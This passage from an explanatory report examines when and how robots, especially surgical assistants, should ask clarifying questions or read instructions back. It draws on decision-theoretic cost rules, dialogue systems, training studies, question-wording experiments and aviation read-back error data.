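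Newer models also do better when separate software does the arithmetic. In Derner's household test, CATWAY's mistakes carried an average penalty of 0.28 points per instruction. The alternatives, which included a prompt stating all the penalties, averaged between 0.57 and 0.83. The comparison favours CATWAY somewhat, because it had labelled instructions to learn from and the prompted models had none. In two new robot settings and a separate navigation benchmark, CATWAY's average penalty was significantly lower in only about half of the comparisons, though never significantly higher.

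A good answer also doesn't help if the robot can't interpret it. Pathak and Krishna's scripted person normally answered in the same words as the robot's list of causes. When they replaced these replies with more natural ones, such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", Qwen's success after asking fell from 79% to 54%. A designer should therefore measure q with the replies people really give.

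### When the cost of a mistake is uncertain

Nobody knows C exactly. If p and q don't depend on how serious the mistake is, the designer can use the average loss, though this may be much higher than the usual loss. Suppose a wrong clamp from the tray wastes 20 seconds in 95% of cases. In the other 5%, it is as bad as losing five minutes, because the surgeon needed the right one to control bleeding. The average loss is 34 seconds, and 0.18 × 34 is about 6.1, so the robot should now ask, but only by a small margin. A robot that could recognise bleeding would do better still, because it could use the higher figure when there was bleeding and the lower one otherwise.

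For the vessel, the exact figure matters less. Asking is the better choice whenever a wrong removal is worse than a 333-second delay, so a designer who sets C at 1,000 seconds could be too high by a factor of nearly three and still make the same decision. In general, if every plausible value of C leads to the same decision, there is no need to argue about which value is right.

The chance of an error and the harm it would do can rise together. When an operation goes badly, people shout over alarms, so the robot is more likely to mishear when mistakes are most harmful. Multiplying the average p − q by the average C would then underestimate the value of asking. Questions also become more of a burden if the robot asks too often. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) accounts for this with a penalty for asking that is highest just after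 the last question and then falls over time.

### From calendar software to hidden intentions

The rule applies standard decision theory, and software designers used it before robot designers did. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a person's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut could then open the calendar, ask whether the person wanted it, or do nothing. The value of each choice depends on whether the person wanted the help. The values below are illustrative, with 1 as the best outcome.

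| | Help wanted | Help not wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0.2 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 1 |

When the probability that the person wants the calendar is 50%, acting is worth 0.6 on average, asking 0.75 and doing nothing 0.65, so the program should ask. Below about 38% it should do nothing, and above about 71% it should act. If the person is concentrating on something else, so that an unwanted calendar is worth 0 instead of 0.2, the threshold for acting rises to 78%. LookOut let users set these values, or set the two thresholds directly.

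A surgical robot has the same three choices when it anticipates a request. If it predicts the surgeon will want a clamp, it can bring one, ask, or wait.

*Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (Paek and Horvitz, 2000) extended the idea to spoken conversation. Its system, Quartet, estimated whether the person was addressing it, whether it had recognised the words, whether it had understood what the person wanted, and whether the two were engaged in the same activity. It then chose the response with the highest expected value. In one example, a visitor asked a computer receptionist about a friend on the third floor. The recogniser garbled the sentence, and the system's best guess, at about 50%, was that the visitor wanted directions. Quartet asked the visitor to repeat the request because the most likely problem was that it had misrecognised the words.

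Under the cost rule, the robot should ask the kind of question that lowers q the most. If the surgeon asked for a clip and the robot heard "clamp", asking "straight or curved?" barely helps, but asking the surgeon to repeat the word probably does. Quartet could also classify speech as not meant for it, and so ignore what a presenter said after turning away from the camera to address the audience. Paek and Horvitz demonstrated these behaviours with examples but did not report error rates.

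Both systems looked only one step ahead, but the answer to one question may be unclear and lead to another. Roy, Pineau and Thrun planned for this in *Spoken Dialogue Management Using Probabilistic Reasoning* (2000), using Flo, a prototype nursing-home robot. They modeled the dialogue as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the speaker's intention is a hidden state that the robot must infer from noisy speech.

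The robot keeps a probability for each possible intention and updates these probabilities whenever it hears something. Suppose it starts with a 50% probability that the surgeon wants the curved clamp and 50% that the surgeon wants the straight one. Its recogniser reports "curved" 90% of the time when the surgeon wants the curved clamp and 20% of the time when the surgeon wants the straight one. After the robot hears "curved" once, the probability of the curved clamp is 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.10), or 82%. If it asks again and hears the same word, the probability rises to 95%, provided that the two recognition errors are independent. A planner works out in advance which action is best for each set of probabilities, taking into account the questions the robot could ask later.

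Flo's planner could choose among 20 actions, half of which were questions or confirmations. Roy and colleagues gave a small penalty for questions and a large one for moving when the person wanted something else. Exact planning was too slow for Flo's 13 states, so they planned using only the most likely intention and a measure of overall uncertainty. In one exchange, Flo heard "that that hello be", asked the person to confirm the place, heard "the bedroom any i" and correctly went to the bedroom.

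In simulation, this planner scored an average of 230.7 points per dialogue, compared with 49.7 for one that treated its interpretation of the speech as certain. The simulated speakers came from the same model that the planner used, which made the task easier. With three real people, the planner made 0.10, 0.10 and 0.18 errors per request, compared with 0.55, 0.83 and 0.36 for the other planner. The person who gained most was the one whose speech the robot recognised worst, and their requests took about a third longer. Three people are too few for a firm conclusion, but this matches the cost rule's prediction that the robot will ask more when it recognises speech less well.

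Roy and colleagues admitted that their planner was too cautious and very sensitive to rewards they had set by hand. In *Learning User Models with Limited Reinforcement*, Doshi and Roy therefore had a voice-controlled wheelchair learn what each user minded. It planned with a sample of possible user models, and if even its safest action had too high an expected loss across them, it asked the user what to do. Over 57 requests from four people, it never tried to drive anyone to the wrong place, though a sample that small is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 5%. The share of dialogues in which it asked what to do fell from 79% in the first half to 48% in the second.

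Recent systems still use the same basic idea. *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (2026) describes a conversational agent that keeps probabilities for the user's possible goals and uses them to decide whether to gather more information or commit.

### Training a robot to ask

Developers can also train a robot by trial and error until it learns when to ask. Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, using a task called Ask-to-Act. A simulated robot in a home is told, for example, "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table", when there are several cups and the user wants a particular green one. The robot has to search the rooms for candidates and narrow them down with yes-or-no questions about appearance, location or size.

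The researchers trained a small vision-language model for 50 million steps in 63 simulated scenes. At each step, it chose one of 116 ready-made skills, such as picking up an object, or wrote a question. Its reward had five parts:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Completes the task | +10 |
| Completes a necessary stage, such as picking up the right cup | +2.5 |
| Asks a useful question | A share of 1 point, divided among the questions the task needs |
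| Asks a question beyond the budget | −0.05 |
| Takes any step | −0.01 |

A separate language model determined beforehand which stages and questions would be useful, using the simulator's full record of where everything was and which object the user wanted. This guidance was essential. The robot never succeeded when it was rewarded only for finishing. Adding rewards for the stages but not for questions gave it a success rate of 34.9% in new scenes.

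With the full reward, the robot completed 89.8% of tasks in new scenes and 65.2% of tasks with new, harder ambiguities. A version that couldn't ask questions completed 33.7% and 22.4%, about the same as picking a candidate at random. Asking questions clearly helped, but the robot asked about two and a half times as many as the tasks required.

This is unsurprising given the reward. A question beyond the budget loses the robot 0.06 points, including the step, while finishing the task earns 10, so the question is worth asking if it raises the chance of success by as little as 0.6 percentage points. That threshold matches the ratio of k to C for the vessel in the clamp example (6 to 1,000), whereas for the tray a question has to cut the chance of error by 30 percentage points. In effect, the training penalized a wrong cup as heavily, relative to asking a question, as the clamp example penalizes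 wrongly opening a blood vessel. Versions trained with larger question budgets succeeded more often but asked more questions.

Ask-to-Act also says little about when a robot should act without asking, because every task needed at least one question. The user was a language model that had the answer and kept responding however often it was asked, and the robot's movement skills worked perfectly. A version for surgery would need many clear instructions in its training, and penalties that differ between actions. Training also builds the penalties into the robot, so a hospital that wanted fewer questions would probably have to retrain it. CATWAY keeps the penalties in a separate table that the hospital can edit.

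### A small step instead of a question

Sometimes the robot can do something easy and reversible that reveals the answer. Horvitz recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly when a program is unsure. If LookOut couldn't tell which day an email referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week and let the user pick the day.

For the tray, the robot could move its gripper over the curved clamp and pause for a second before picking it up. If this lets the surgeon catch enough mistakes to cut the chance of error from 20% to 8%, the average time lost is 1 + 0.08 × 20 = 2.6 seconds, compared with 4 seconds for acting at once and 6.4 seconds for asking. But if the surgeon isn't looking, the pause wastes a second and the chance of error stays at 20%.

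The robot can also check its own sensors. In Pathak and Krishna's simulation, a classifier identified the cause of a failed grasp 99% of the time from force readings but no more than 55% of the time from camera images. When the penalty was 6 or more for asking a question and 0.5 for reading the sensors, reading the sensors became the best choice for four of the six models. The other two couldn't use the readings well alongside the images, so the designer has to test whether a given model benefits from them.

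A step is suitable only if it would do no harm if the robot has misunderstood. Opening the vessel clamp slightly to see what happens fails this test. Resting the gripper on the clamp's handle might pass if the approach is safe, and it would show the surgeon which clamp the robot had chosen. It wouldn't show whether the robot had missed the word "don't", so the robot would still have to ask before opening the clamp.

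### Can a designer put a price on harm?

One objection to the cost rule is that bleeding can't be converted into seconds. Derner concedes that the costs in CATWAY "state a preference rather than an estimate". People also find it hard to state such preferences as numbers. Doshi and Roy found that even users in their own laboratory struggled to enter values that would produce the behaviour they wanted, so their wheelchair asked about actions instead.

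It also matters whose preferences the values reflect. LookOut users put up with both the unnecessary questions and the unwanted calendars, so it made sense to let them set the values. In surgery, a robot's questions interrupt the surgeon, but its mistakes can injure the patient. A surgeon who found the questions annoying could set the robot to ask fewer of them, putting the patient at greater risk.

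A further problem is that as robots improve, the rule relies more heavily on p, the chance of a misreading, while p becomes harder to check. If p for the vessel instruction fell from 2% to 0.5%, and asking still removed nine tenths of the errors, a question would take 6 seconds and save only 4.5 on average, so the robot would stop asking. But a hospital would need about 600 correct removals in a row to show with 95% confidence that p was below 0.5%, and it may not see that many for years.

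This is a reason to keep the briefing's list of actions that always need confirmation, however sure the robot is. Such a list still implies a judgment about how bad an error would be. Requiring a six-second question that lowers the chance of error by only 0.1 percentage points makes sense only if a wrong removal is at least as bad as a 6,000-second delay. But a surgical team can agree that opening a vessel by mistake is at least that bad much more easily than it can agree on an exact figure. The team also decides in advance, so the decision doesn't depend on a confidence estimate produced during the operation.

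Unlike the cost rule, fixed classes can't account for harm caused by the delay of asking. In an emergency, leaving the clamp on for another six seconds may harm the patient. The robot can shorten the delay by moving its gripper into position while it asks, if that movement is safe. Fixed classes can also grow until the robot confirms nearly everything, because adding an action to the list always looks like the careful choice.

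The most sensible arrangement uses fixed classes for the extremes and the cost rule for cases in between. The class has to depend on the situation as well as the verb, because opening a clamp on an artery is more dangerous than opening one on spare tubing. If the robot can't tell which class an action belongs to, it should use the stricter one. The table assumes that a question takes six seconds.

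| Class of action | Example | Check needed |
|---|---|---|
| Halts the robot | "Stop" | None. The robot obeys at once, because an unnecessary halt usually costs only seconds. |
| Harmless and undone at once | Pointing to a clamp on the tray | None. The robot acts on its best reading and the speaker corrects it. |
| Undone in seconds | Handing over a clamp | The cost rule, with C at about 20 seconds. The robot asks only if that would cut the chance of error by more than 30 percentage points. Otherwise it can pause over its choice. |
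| Undone in minutes, without harming the patient | Discarding the only curved clamp | The cost rule, with a higher C. At 120 seconds, the robot asks if that would cut the chance of error by more than 5 points. |
| Impossible to undo, or likely to cause injury if wrong | Opening a clamp on a blood vessel | Explicit confirmation from the surgeon every time, however sure the robot is. |
| Beyond the robot's ability or the speaker's authority | A trainee tells the robot to open the vessel clamp | No confirmation from that speaker is enough. The robot declines and gives the reason. |

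## Wording the question

The wording of a robot's question affects how long the exchange takes and how likely the robot is to be wrong afterwards. In the earlier example of handing over a clamp, a six-second question took more time than it saved. But "Straight or curved?" takes about a second to say. If the whole exchange takes two seconds and still leaves a 2% chance of error, the average time lost is 2 + 0.02 × 20 = 2.4 seconds, compared with 4 seconds for acting at once, so the shorter question is worth asking.

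### Five forms of question

| Form | Example | What it costs | Answer it draws | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request to repeat | "Say again?" | The speaker has to say the whole instruction again | Usually the same words | The robot heard the words, but they fit two clamps |
| Open question | "Which clamp?" | The speaker has to think of a description | Anything, such as "the one I had before" | The robot can't interpret the description |
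| Yes-or-no question about one candidate | "The curved one?" | Little if the guess is right, several rounds if it is wrong | "Yes", "no" or a correction | Many candidates remain after a "no", or the "yes" was for someone else |
| List of candidates | "The straight clamp or the curved one?" | More time for each candidate | One item from the list | The list is too long to remember, or the right clamp isn't on it |
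| Question about a distinguishing property | "What length?" | About the same however many candidates there are | One or two words | The candidates share the property, or the speaker doesn't know it |

Asking the speaker to repeat an instruction is the right choice when the robot has missed a word, but a poor response to ambiguity, because a surgeon who asked for "the clamp" will probably just say "the clamp" again. A sample robot reply in *Consequences and Factors of Stylistic Differences in Human-Robot Dialogue* (2018) avoids this by saying that the robot isn't sure which object the person means and asking for another description. *Spoken Language Interaction with Robots* noted in 2020 that designers had a well-established list of remedies for misheard speech, but only a handful for instructions that were ambiguous or impossible in the robot's surroundings.

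### Which forms people prefer

In *Resolution of Referential Ambiguity in Human-Robot Dialogue Using Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Pragmatics*, Williams and Scheutz cite a 2015 experiment by Marge and Rudnicky in which people preferred a robot that listed the possible referents to one that asked an open question or a yes-or-no question about a single candidate. They seemed to prefer the list even when another form of question would have been more efficient.

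Williams and Scheutz then tested how long the list could be. They asked 30 people online to imagine telling a robot to "pick up the mug" when the table held two to six mugs of different colours. With two mugs, 70% preferred a list ("Would you like the red mug or the orange mug?") to "Which mug would you like?" With three mugs, only 20% preferred the list, and even fewer did with four or more. These results support a limit of about two items on a list, but they don't show what should replace a longer one, because the test didn't include a yes-or-no question.

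In a second experiment, 92 people wrote their own questions about bottles, markers or mugs on a table. When there were three or four candidates, the most common questions all asked about colour, such as "Which color?" Another 182 people then chose between these questions and one produced by the robot's software, "Which one do you need?" About 76% chose a colour question when there were three candidates and 80% when there were four. Random choices would have produced almost the same result, because three of the four options in the first case and four of the five in the second were colour questions. The questions people wrote themselves are better evidence for asking about colour, although the objects differed mainly in colour and the instructions had already described them by colour.

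Wording also matters between questions of the same form. In the first experiment, 80% preferred "Would you like the red mug or the green mug?" to "Do you mean the red mug or the green mug?" Williams and Scheutz think this is because the first version shows that the robot has understood what the person wants done. But few people wanted needless repetition. In the second experiment, 45% chose "Do you need" followed by the two objects, while 9% chose the software's version, which repeated "do you need" before the second object. A robot could therefore ask "Straight or curved?" when the action is obvious, and "Shall I hand you the straight clamp or the curved one?" when the surgeon might only want a clamp ready.

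These participants were at a computer with nothing else to do, and the researchers didn't measure how quickly or accurately anyone answered. People also behave differently when they have to ask the questions themselves. In *Decision-Theoretic Question Generation for Situated Reference Resolution*, Gervits, Kadomatsu and colleagues (2021) had 22 people operate a virtual robot that put away unfamiliar tools on a spacecraft. An experimenter typed instructions with invented tool names, such as "sonic optimizer", and answered the participants' questions.

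Half of what the participants typed consisted of questions beginning with words like "what", "where" or "how". Only 15% were yes-or-no questions and 3% were lists of options. The participants asked most about colour, although only half of the tool types varied in colour. They needed an average of 1.72 questions to resolve an ambiguity, fewer than the roughly three the researchers had expected.

Lists were rare despite the preference for them, partly because someone who has never seen a sonic optimizer can't easily list the possible ones. Some of the open questions were also about places and procedures, such as how to open a locker. A robot at the operating table can identify its instruments better than these participants could identify their tools, so it can offer two clamps by name. With three or more, asking about a property is more promising.

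### Choosing the most informative question

A robot can calculate which question should remove the most uncertainty. Suppose a tray holds four clamps: short straight, long straight, short curved and long curved, each with a different colour of tape on its handle. The surgeon says "the clamp", and the robot assigns equal probability to all four.

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each candidate. Four equally likely clamps give 2 bits of entropy, two give 1 bit, and certainty gives 0. The information gain of a question is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after the answer:

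- **"Straight or curved?"** Either answer leaves two clamps, or 1 bit. The gain is 2 − 1 = 1 bit.
- **"The short curved one?"** A "yes" (one chance in four) leaves no uncertainty. A "no" leaves three clamps, or 1.58 bits. The average is 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so the gain is 0.81 bits.
- **"What colour is the tape?"** Any answer identifies the clamp, so the gain is the full 2 bits.

The best question changes if the robot already considers one clamp more likely than the others. If the surgeon has just used the short curved clamp, the robot might give it a probability of 70% and each of the others 10%. Asking whether the surgeon wants that clamp now gains 0.88 bits, while asking about shape gains only 0.72. Asking about the tape colour would still identify the clamp if the surgeon knows the colour. But a surgeon looking at the wound may know that they want a curved clamp without knowing that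 its tape is blue.

If four clamps are equally likely, a robot that asks about them one at a time needs 2.25 questions on average, only slightly more than the two it needs to ask about shape and then length. With 16 equally likely instruments, asking about them one at a time takes 8.4 questions on average, while halving the candidates with each question takes four. Choosing questions carefully therefore matters most when there are many candidates, and is largely unnecessary for a small tray like the one in the earlier briefing example.

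According to Williams and Scheutz, Deits and colleagues used information gain in 2013 to choose yes-or-no questions about an object's properties. A robot can use the same calculation to choose which part of an instruction to ask about. In *Improving Grounded Natural Language Understanding through Human-Robot Dialog* (2019), the robot keeps separate probabilities for the action, object, recipient and places, and asks the question with the highest expected information gain. If the surgeon's instruction clearly refers to the curved clamp but could mean either handing it over or putting it away, the robot should ask about the action.

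Information gain weights all mistakes equally, so the robot should also compare the harm they are likely to cause. If two clamps of slightly different lengths would do the same job, asking which one the speaker means gains a bit of information but does not reduce that harm.

### When the speaker doesn't know where something is

People sometimes can't answer the most direct question. In *A Model-Agnostic Approach for Semantically Driven Disambiguation in Human-Robot Interaction*, Dogan, Patel and colleagues (2024) showed ten people a video tour of a cluttered home and asked each of them to tell a robot to fetch eight objects. Only 29 of the 80 instructions gave the right room and location. Of the rest, 22 were ambiguous, 16 were wrong and 13 didn't say where the object was.

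Their robot therefore asks about the object's state, which people are more likely to remember. A cup full of coffee is probably not in a cupboard, and a dirty bowl is more likely to be in the sink than a clean one. The software estimates the probability that the object is in each room. If no room reaches a set threshold, it calculates how much it would learn by asking about each feature, such as the object's material, fullness or cleanliness, and asks about the most informative one. It predicts the room first and then the place within it.

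The researchers tested this on 713 descriptions of household objects, allowing at most two questions per attempt to find an object. The table shows how often their best purpose-built model's first guess was correct.

| Questions | Correct room | Correct place |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 21% |
| Chosen at random | 58% | 50% |
| Chosen by information gain | 72% | 61% |

Predicting the room first raised accuracy in finding the place from 21% to 30% without any questions. Most of the remaining improvement came from asking any relevant question, and choosing the question well added another 11 to 14 percentage points. Llama 3.1 70B found the right room 50% of the time with its own questions and 73% with questions chosen by information gain, but for GPT-4o, how the questions were chosen made almost no difference.

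In this test, the software took its answers from labels that three people had prepared while watching the videos, instead of from a live user, so the results leave out mistakes that a hurried or forgetful user would make. The approach could still help if a clamp goes missing during surgery. A nurse who doesn't know where it is may remember whether anyone has used it, and that answer would determine whether the robot should search the clean instruments or the used ones.

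### Describing the options

A well-chosen question still fails if the listener can't tell which objects the robot is describing. Tellex, Knepper and colleagues (2014), in *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics*, studied this problem with robots that assembled IKEA tables and asked a person for help when they got stuck. The robots were making requests rather than asking clarifying questions, but both require the robot to identify an object in words.

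A simple method is to pick the phrase that best fits the object. This favours short phrases, because each extra word might not fit. Suppose "the clamp" scores 0.9 for both the straight and the curved clamp, while "the curved clamp" scores 0.8 for the curved one and 0.1 for the straight one. If the robot means the curved clamp, it will choose "the clamp" because 0.9 is higher than 0.8.

The researchers' better method estimates how likely the listener is to understand a phrase as intended. It divides the phrase's score for the intended action by the sum of its scores for all the possible actions. "The clamp" gets 0.9 ÷ 1.8 = 50%, and "the curved clamp" gets 0.8 ÷ 0.9 = 89%, so the robot includes "curved". The robot adds detail only when the listener might otherwise pick the wrong object.

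In the online test from *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics*, people saw a scene, read a request and chose which of five videos showed the right response, so random guessing would have been right 20% of the time.

| How the robot worded the request | Example | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | "Help me." | 21% |
| Template with a part number | "Please hand me part 2." | 47% |
| Best fit to the object | "Give me the white leg." | 52% |
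| Estimate of what the listener will understand | "Give me the white leg that is on the black table." | 64% |
| Written by the researchers | A full sentence naming the leg, its place and where to put it | 94% |

The robot had a small vocabulary, and people often confused a leg "near" the table with one "under" it. A current language model would probably write sentences closer to the researchers' own, but a designer could still use the listener estimate to check that each description fits only one object. A robot can easily make the mistake of using part numbers, since its software may track "clamp 2" and "clamp 3", names the surgeon has never heard.

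The researchers also tested "Please help me" against the listener-based method with 16 people and real robots. The more specific requests raised the share of error-free responses from 57% to 78%. People also responded faster on average (25 seconds instead of 33), but this difference could have been due to chance. Some participants replied with questions of their own, which the robots couldn't answer. A surgical robot that asks "the one on the left?" should be prepared to answer if someone asks whose left it means.

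### What people and language models ask about

People rarely ask which object someone means when they can just try something. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, examined 100 conversations from a building game in Minecraft. In each game, an architect who could see a target structure typed instructions to a builder, who placed coloured blocks. The researchers compared the builders' questions with those that language models asked at the same points.

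The players asked 182 clarifying questions and 218 confirmation questions, but the researchers found only one ambiguous reference that was close to the subject of a later clarifying question. People mostly asked about missing task details, such as "what color blocks?" or "how should they be oriented". They also built something and then asked "like that?", which none of the models did.

In one conversation, the architect asked for a block on each side of "the previous one". The human builder guessed wrong and corrected the mistake after the architect objected. A model given the same conversation asked which block the architect meant. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, asked a relevant question about five of the 16 ambiguous references to things in the game world, while the human builders asked about none.

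Madge and colleagues conclude that models ask more about references and less about the task than people do. The evidence about references is clearer, but it partly reflects the test design. The models were required to include a question if anything might be unclear, and the required answer format had a space for one. In tests by Yeke and colleagues, models without such a prompt rarely held back from acting. The evidence about task questions consists mainly of examples, and in several of them the models asked much the same thing as the person. The models were also fairly old or small, and received the game world as coordinates instead of pictures.

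The players' behaviour made sense in the game because many of the ambiguous phrases were remarks like "that's perfect", where the exact meaning of "that" didn't matter, and a misplaced block was easy to remove. Pausing the gripper over a clamp on the tray is a similar strategy, but a robot can't open a clamp on a vessel and then ask "like that?" The players' questions about missing details are a better model for surgery, where the robot may need to know how far to move or whether the surgeon wants something now or soon.

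### Asking and moving in one system

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask-to-Clarify*, built a robot that can hold a short conversation and then carry out the task. Its language model takes in the scene and the instruction. If the instruction is ambiguous, the model outputs a question and a marker that keeps the arm still. After one or more answers, it writes out a complete instruction and checks that the object is there. If so, it passes the instruction to a separate network that moves the arm. Otherwise, it refuses.

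Tests of the new system covered 11 real tasks with 20 attempts each. In one, the person said "Put the fruit on the plate" and wanted the apple, the peach or the orange. Others involved pouring, stacking blocks and dropping a cube through a slot. The robot identified the right target and completed the task in 82.7% of attempts. The success rate was 79.1% for π0, a strong robot-control model that received the clear instruction from the start, and 78.2% for a system that combined π0 with a much larger language model for the conversation. With 220 attempts per system, the differences are only eight and ten attempts, so the three are best regarded as about equal. The new system's success rate was nearly the same when it received clear instructions, which suggests that few failures came from the conversation.

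For designers, the most useful result is that the robot completely lost its ability to ask questions when the researchers let training on arm movements change the language model as well. They solved this by first teaching it to ask questions, then freezing the language model while they trained the rest. A hospital that has a supplier retrain its robot to handle a new clamp should therefore check both that the robot can grip the clamp and that it still asks questions.

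Every instruction in the main test was ambiguous, so the results don't show how often the robot would ask a needless question. Natural voice communication is still future work for this system. The training conversations had one to three rounds of questions and came from pictures of the same tasks as the test, so the test was more like the training data than an operating room would be.

Some instructions leave out several details. Hromei, Borazio and colleagues (2025), in *Training Multi-Modal LLMs through Dialogue Planning for HRI*, trained models to plan a series of questions for a block-building world. For the instruction "Add some blocks above the easternmost purple column", the model plans questions about the number of blocks, their colour, their arrangement and the direction, then a confirmation of the whole instruction. It revises the plan after each reply, so it can drop a question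 the person has already answered. Planning also helps put the questions in order, because a question about an object's orientation may make sense only after its location is settled.

In the study, planning improved the models' responses and reduced repetition. But four questions before one movement would be too many in most operations. For a clamp, the robot should fill in what it can from the briefing, such as the agreed meaning of "a little", and ask only about the detail where a wrong guess could do the most harm.

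### Vague and wrong answers

People don't always give the kind of answer a question calls for. In an example from *Balancing Efficiency and Coverage in Human-Robot Dialogue Collection* (2018), a person tells a robot to go forward. The robot replies that it doesn't know where or when to stop, and that the person can give a distance or name an object. Although this reply is clear, the person repeats the vague command, saying, "can you move forward".

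Repeating the question is unlikely to help in such a case, but the robot can switch to a form that is easier to answer. If a surgeon says "a little to the left" and answers "How far?" with "just a bit", the robot can ask "Two millimetres?" The surgeon then only has to accept or correct a number. If the answer is still unclear, the robot should keep the arm still and say what it is waiting for. A limit of two questions, like the one Dogan and colleagues set, suits a search for a cup, but a robot working on a blood vessel shouldn't guess once it reaches the limit.

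Answers can also be wrong, or the robot can mishear them. If it confuses "straight" and "curved" one time in ten, the question "Straight or curved?" yields only 0.53 bits of information instead of 1. This is a reason to choose answer words that sound different and to ask about properties that the robot's cameras can recognise. Hearing "curved" correctly doesn't help if the robot has swapped the labels of the two clamps.

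The robot in *Improving Grounded Natural Language Understanding through Human-Robot Dialog* allows for such errors by combining each new answer with its earlier estimate. For example, if it had put the probability of the straight clamp at 20% and then heard "straight", equal weighting would raise this to 60%. It could then ask again before acting. The designer has to set the weight carefully, because a surgeon who has clearly said "straight" will not want to be asked again.

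A list creates a further risk if the right answer isn't on it. If the surgeon wants the long curved clamp but a swab hides it, the robot may offer only the two clamps it can see, and a busy surgeon may pick the nearest match or just say "yes". When the answer to an either-or question is "yes", the robot should treat the question as unanswered. It should also accept "neither" and then ask an open question.

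### Questions that imply consent

A question about the details of an instruction can suggest that the robot is willing to carry it out. Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, give the example of a person who tells a robot to punch "the student" when two students are present. The robot asks, "Do you mean Alice or Bob?" When the person chooses Alice, the robot refuses because punching her is forbidden, but the refusal does not undo the suggestion that it might have punched Bob.

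The reason is that people expect a question to be relevant. If the robot would refuse whichever student the person named, it would have no need to ask which one. Many robots still ask because their software resolves the ambiguity before checking whether the action is allowed. In earlier experiments by the same research group, people who had observed such an exchange believed more strongly that the robot would consider the action permissible, and they also came to see it as more permissible themselves.

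Jackson and Williams propose checking every possible meaning before the robot says anything. The software simulates each one and removes those that are forbidden or that the robot can't do. What happens next depends on how many remain:

- If none remains, the robot declines and explains why it can't do each one.
- If one remains, the robot says that it assumes the person meant this and begins.
- If several remain, the robot asks the person to choose among those only.

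In tests with human participants, this reduced both problems. It also saves time because the robot doesn't ask for details it will never use.

In surgery, the same problem could arise from an instruction that is harmful only at that moment. Suppose two vessels are clamped, and a trainee who has no authority over either clamp says "take the clamp off." If the robot asks "The upper one or the lower one?", the trainee may conclude that one of them is safe to remove. The robot should say that it can't remove either clamp without the surgeon's instruction.

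The rule for a single remaining meaning is riskier. If the surgeon gives the same instruction and the robot's records show that the upper clamp has to stay on, the robot would assume the surgeon meant the lower one and start to open it. But those records may be out of date, or the surgeon may have meant the upper clamp by mistake. Opening a vessel clamp should require explicit confirmation even when the software has ruled out every other meaning.

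Removing options the robot can't carry out has a similar drawback at the tray. If the straight clamp is out of reach, the robot would say it assumes "the clamp" means the curved one and start to fetch it, without explaining why. It would do better to say, "I can't reach the straight clamp. Do you want the curved one?" The surgeon then learns why there is only one option and can ask a nurse for the straight clamp.

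## Reading the instruction back before acting

A clarifying question helps only if the robot has detected that something is unclear. If the speech recogniser drops a "don't" from the instruction, the robot has no reason to ask. But if it says "Opening the clamp on the artery" before it moves, the surgeon has a chance to stop it.

Pilots and hospital staff also read instructions back to catch errors. The number of errors this catches varies a great deal between studies, partly because the person listening to the read-back is often busy with something else.

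### The three-step exchange

In the second step of closed-loop communication, the robot reads the instruction back so that the surgeon knows what it is about to do. The surgeon then says "yes" to confirm that they have heard the read-back and agree. AHRQ's *Tool: Check-Back* requires this third step in hospitals because only the sender can say whether the receiver has understood correctly.

*Effect of blindfolding the lead resuscitator on frequency of closed-loop communication* (2025), a study of veterinary resuscitation training, adds that the sender should begin by naming the receiver. At the operating table, this would help when either the robot or an assistant could remove the clamp.

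Air traffic controllers usually don't confirm a correct read-back. The pilot repeats the instruction and carries it out, and the controller speaks up only if something is wrong. In robotics, this is called implicit confirmation, because the pilot treats silence as agreement. Aviation records therefore show how often people object to a wrong read-back when they aren't required to reply.

### How many errors controllers catch

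Cardosi (1993), in *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, examined 47 hours of recordings from eight US centres that handle aircraft between airports. The recordings contained 3,576 clearances, or instructions such as a new altitude or radio frequency. Pilots made 27 errors, fewer than one per 100 clearances, and controllers missed three of them. In one of those three cases, the pilot got both a speed and an air-pressure setting wrong. The controller corrected the pressure setting, which came last, but not the speed, which the pilot gave as 300 knots instead of 200.

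Controllers missed three of the 27 errors and so caught 89%, though with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71 to 98%. In other kinds of airspace they caught a smaller share. *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors* (Cardosi, Falzarano and Han, 1998) reports that controllers corrected 60% of wrong read-backs in the airspace around airports, 63% when handling take-offs and landings, and 50% when directing aircraft on the ground. *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) cites a later study of the airspace around airports in which controllers corrected 8% of errors.

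Workload may explain part of this range. Cardosi and colleagues suspect that busier controllers miss more errors, but a voice recording doesn't show what else the controller was doing. Expectation probably matters too. More than 99% of read-backs are correct, so controllers expect a correct one and sometimes hear it even when the pilot has said something else.

The studies also count errors differently. In 150 exchanges at New York's Kennedy airport, Chen and colleagues found that pilots often changed the order of an instruction or left out which way to turn, and that controllers accepted this. Controllers insisted on a correction in only three exchanges, each time because a runway, taxiway or frequency was wrong. Controllers therefore sometimes notice an error and leave it uncorrected.

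A strict count can make controllers look much worse than they are. Suppose that 1% of read-backs contain a serious error and 5% contain a trivial one, and that controllers correct half of the serious errors and none of the trivial ones. The error rate is then 6%, and 92% of the errors go uncorrected. The later study reported the same two figures, so its results are compatible with controllers catching half of the errors that matter, though this doesn't prove that most of the errors in the study were trivial.

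A surgeon's rate of catching read-back errors is probably closer to the ground controllers' 50% than to 89%. Listening to read-backs is a central part of a controller's job, whereas a surgeon has to do it while looking into a wound. But "Opening the upper clamp" is easier to check than a string of numbers. A missed error is more likely to lead to a wrong action with a robot than with a pilot. A pilot who says the wrong number may still have understood the right one and fly correctly, but a robot that states its plan accurately will do exactly what it said.

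### How much to put in one read-back

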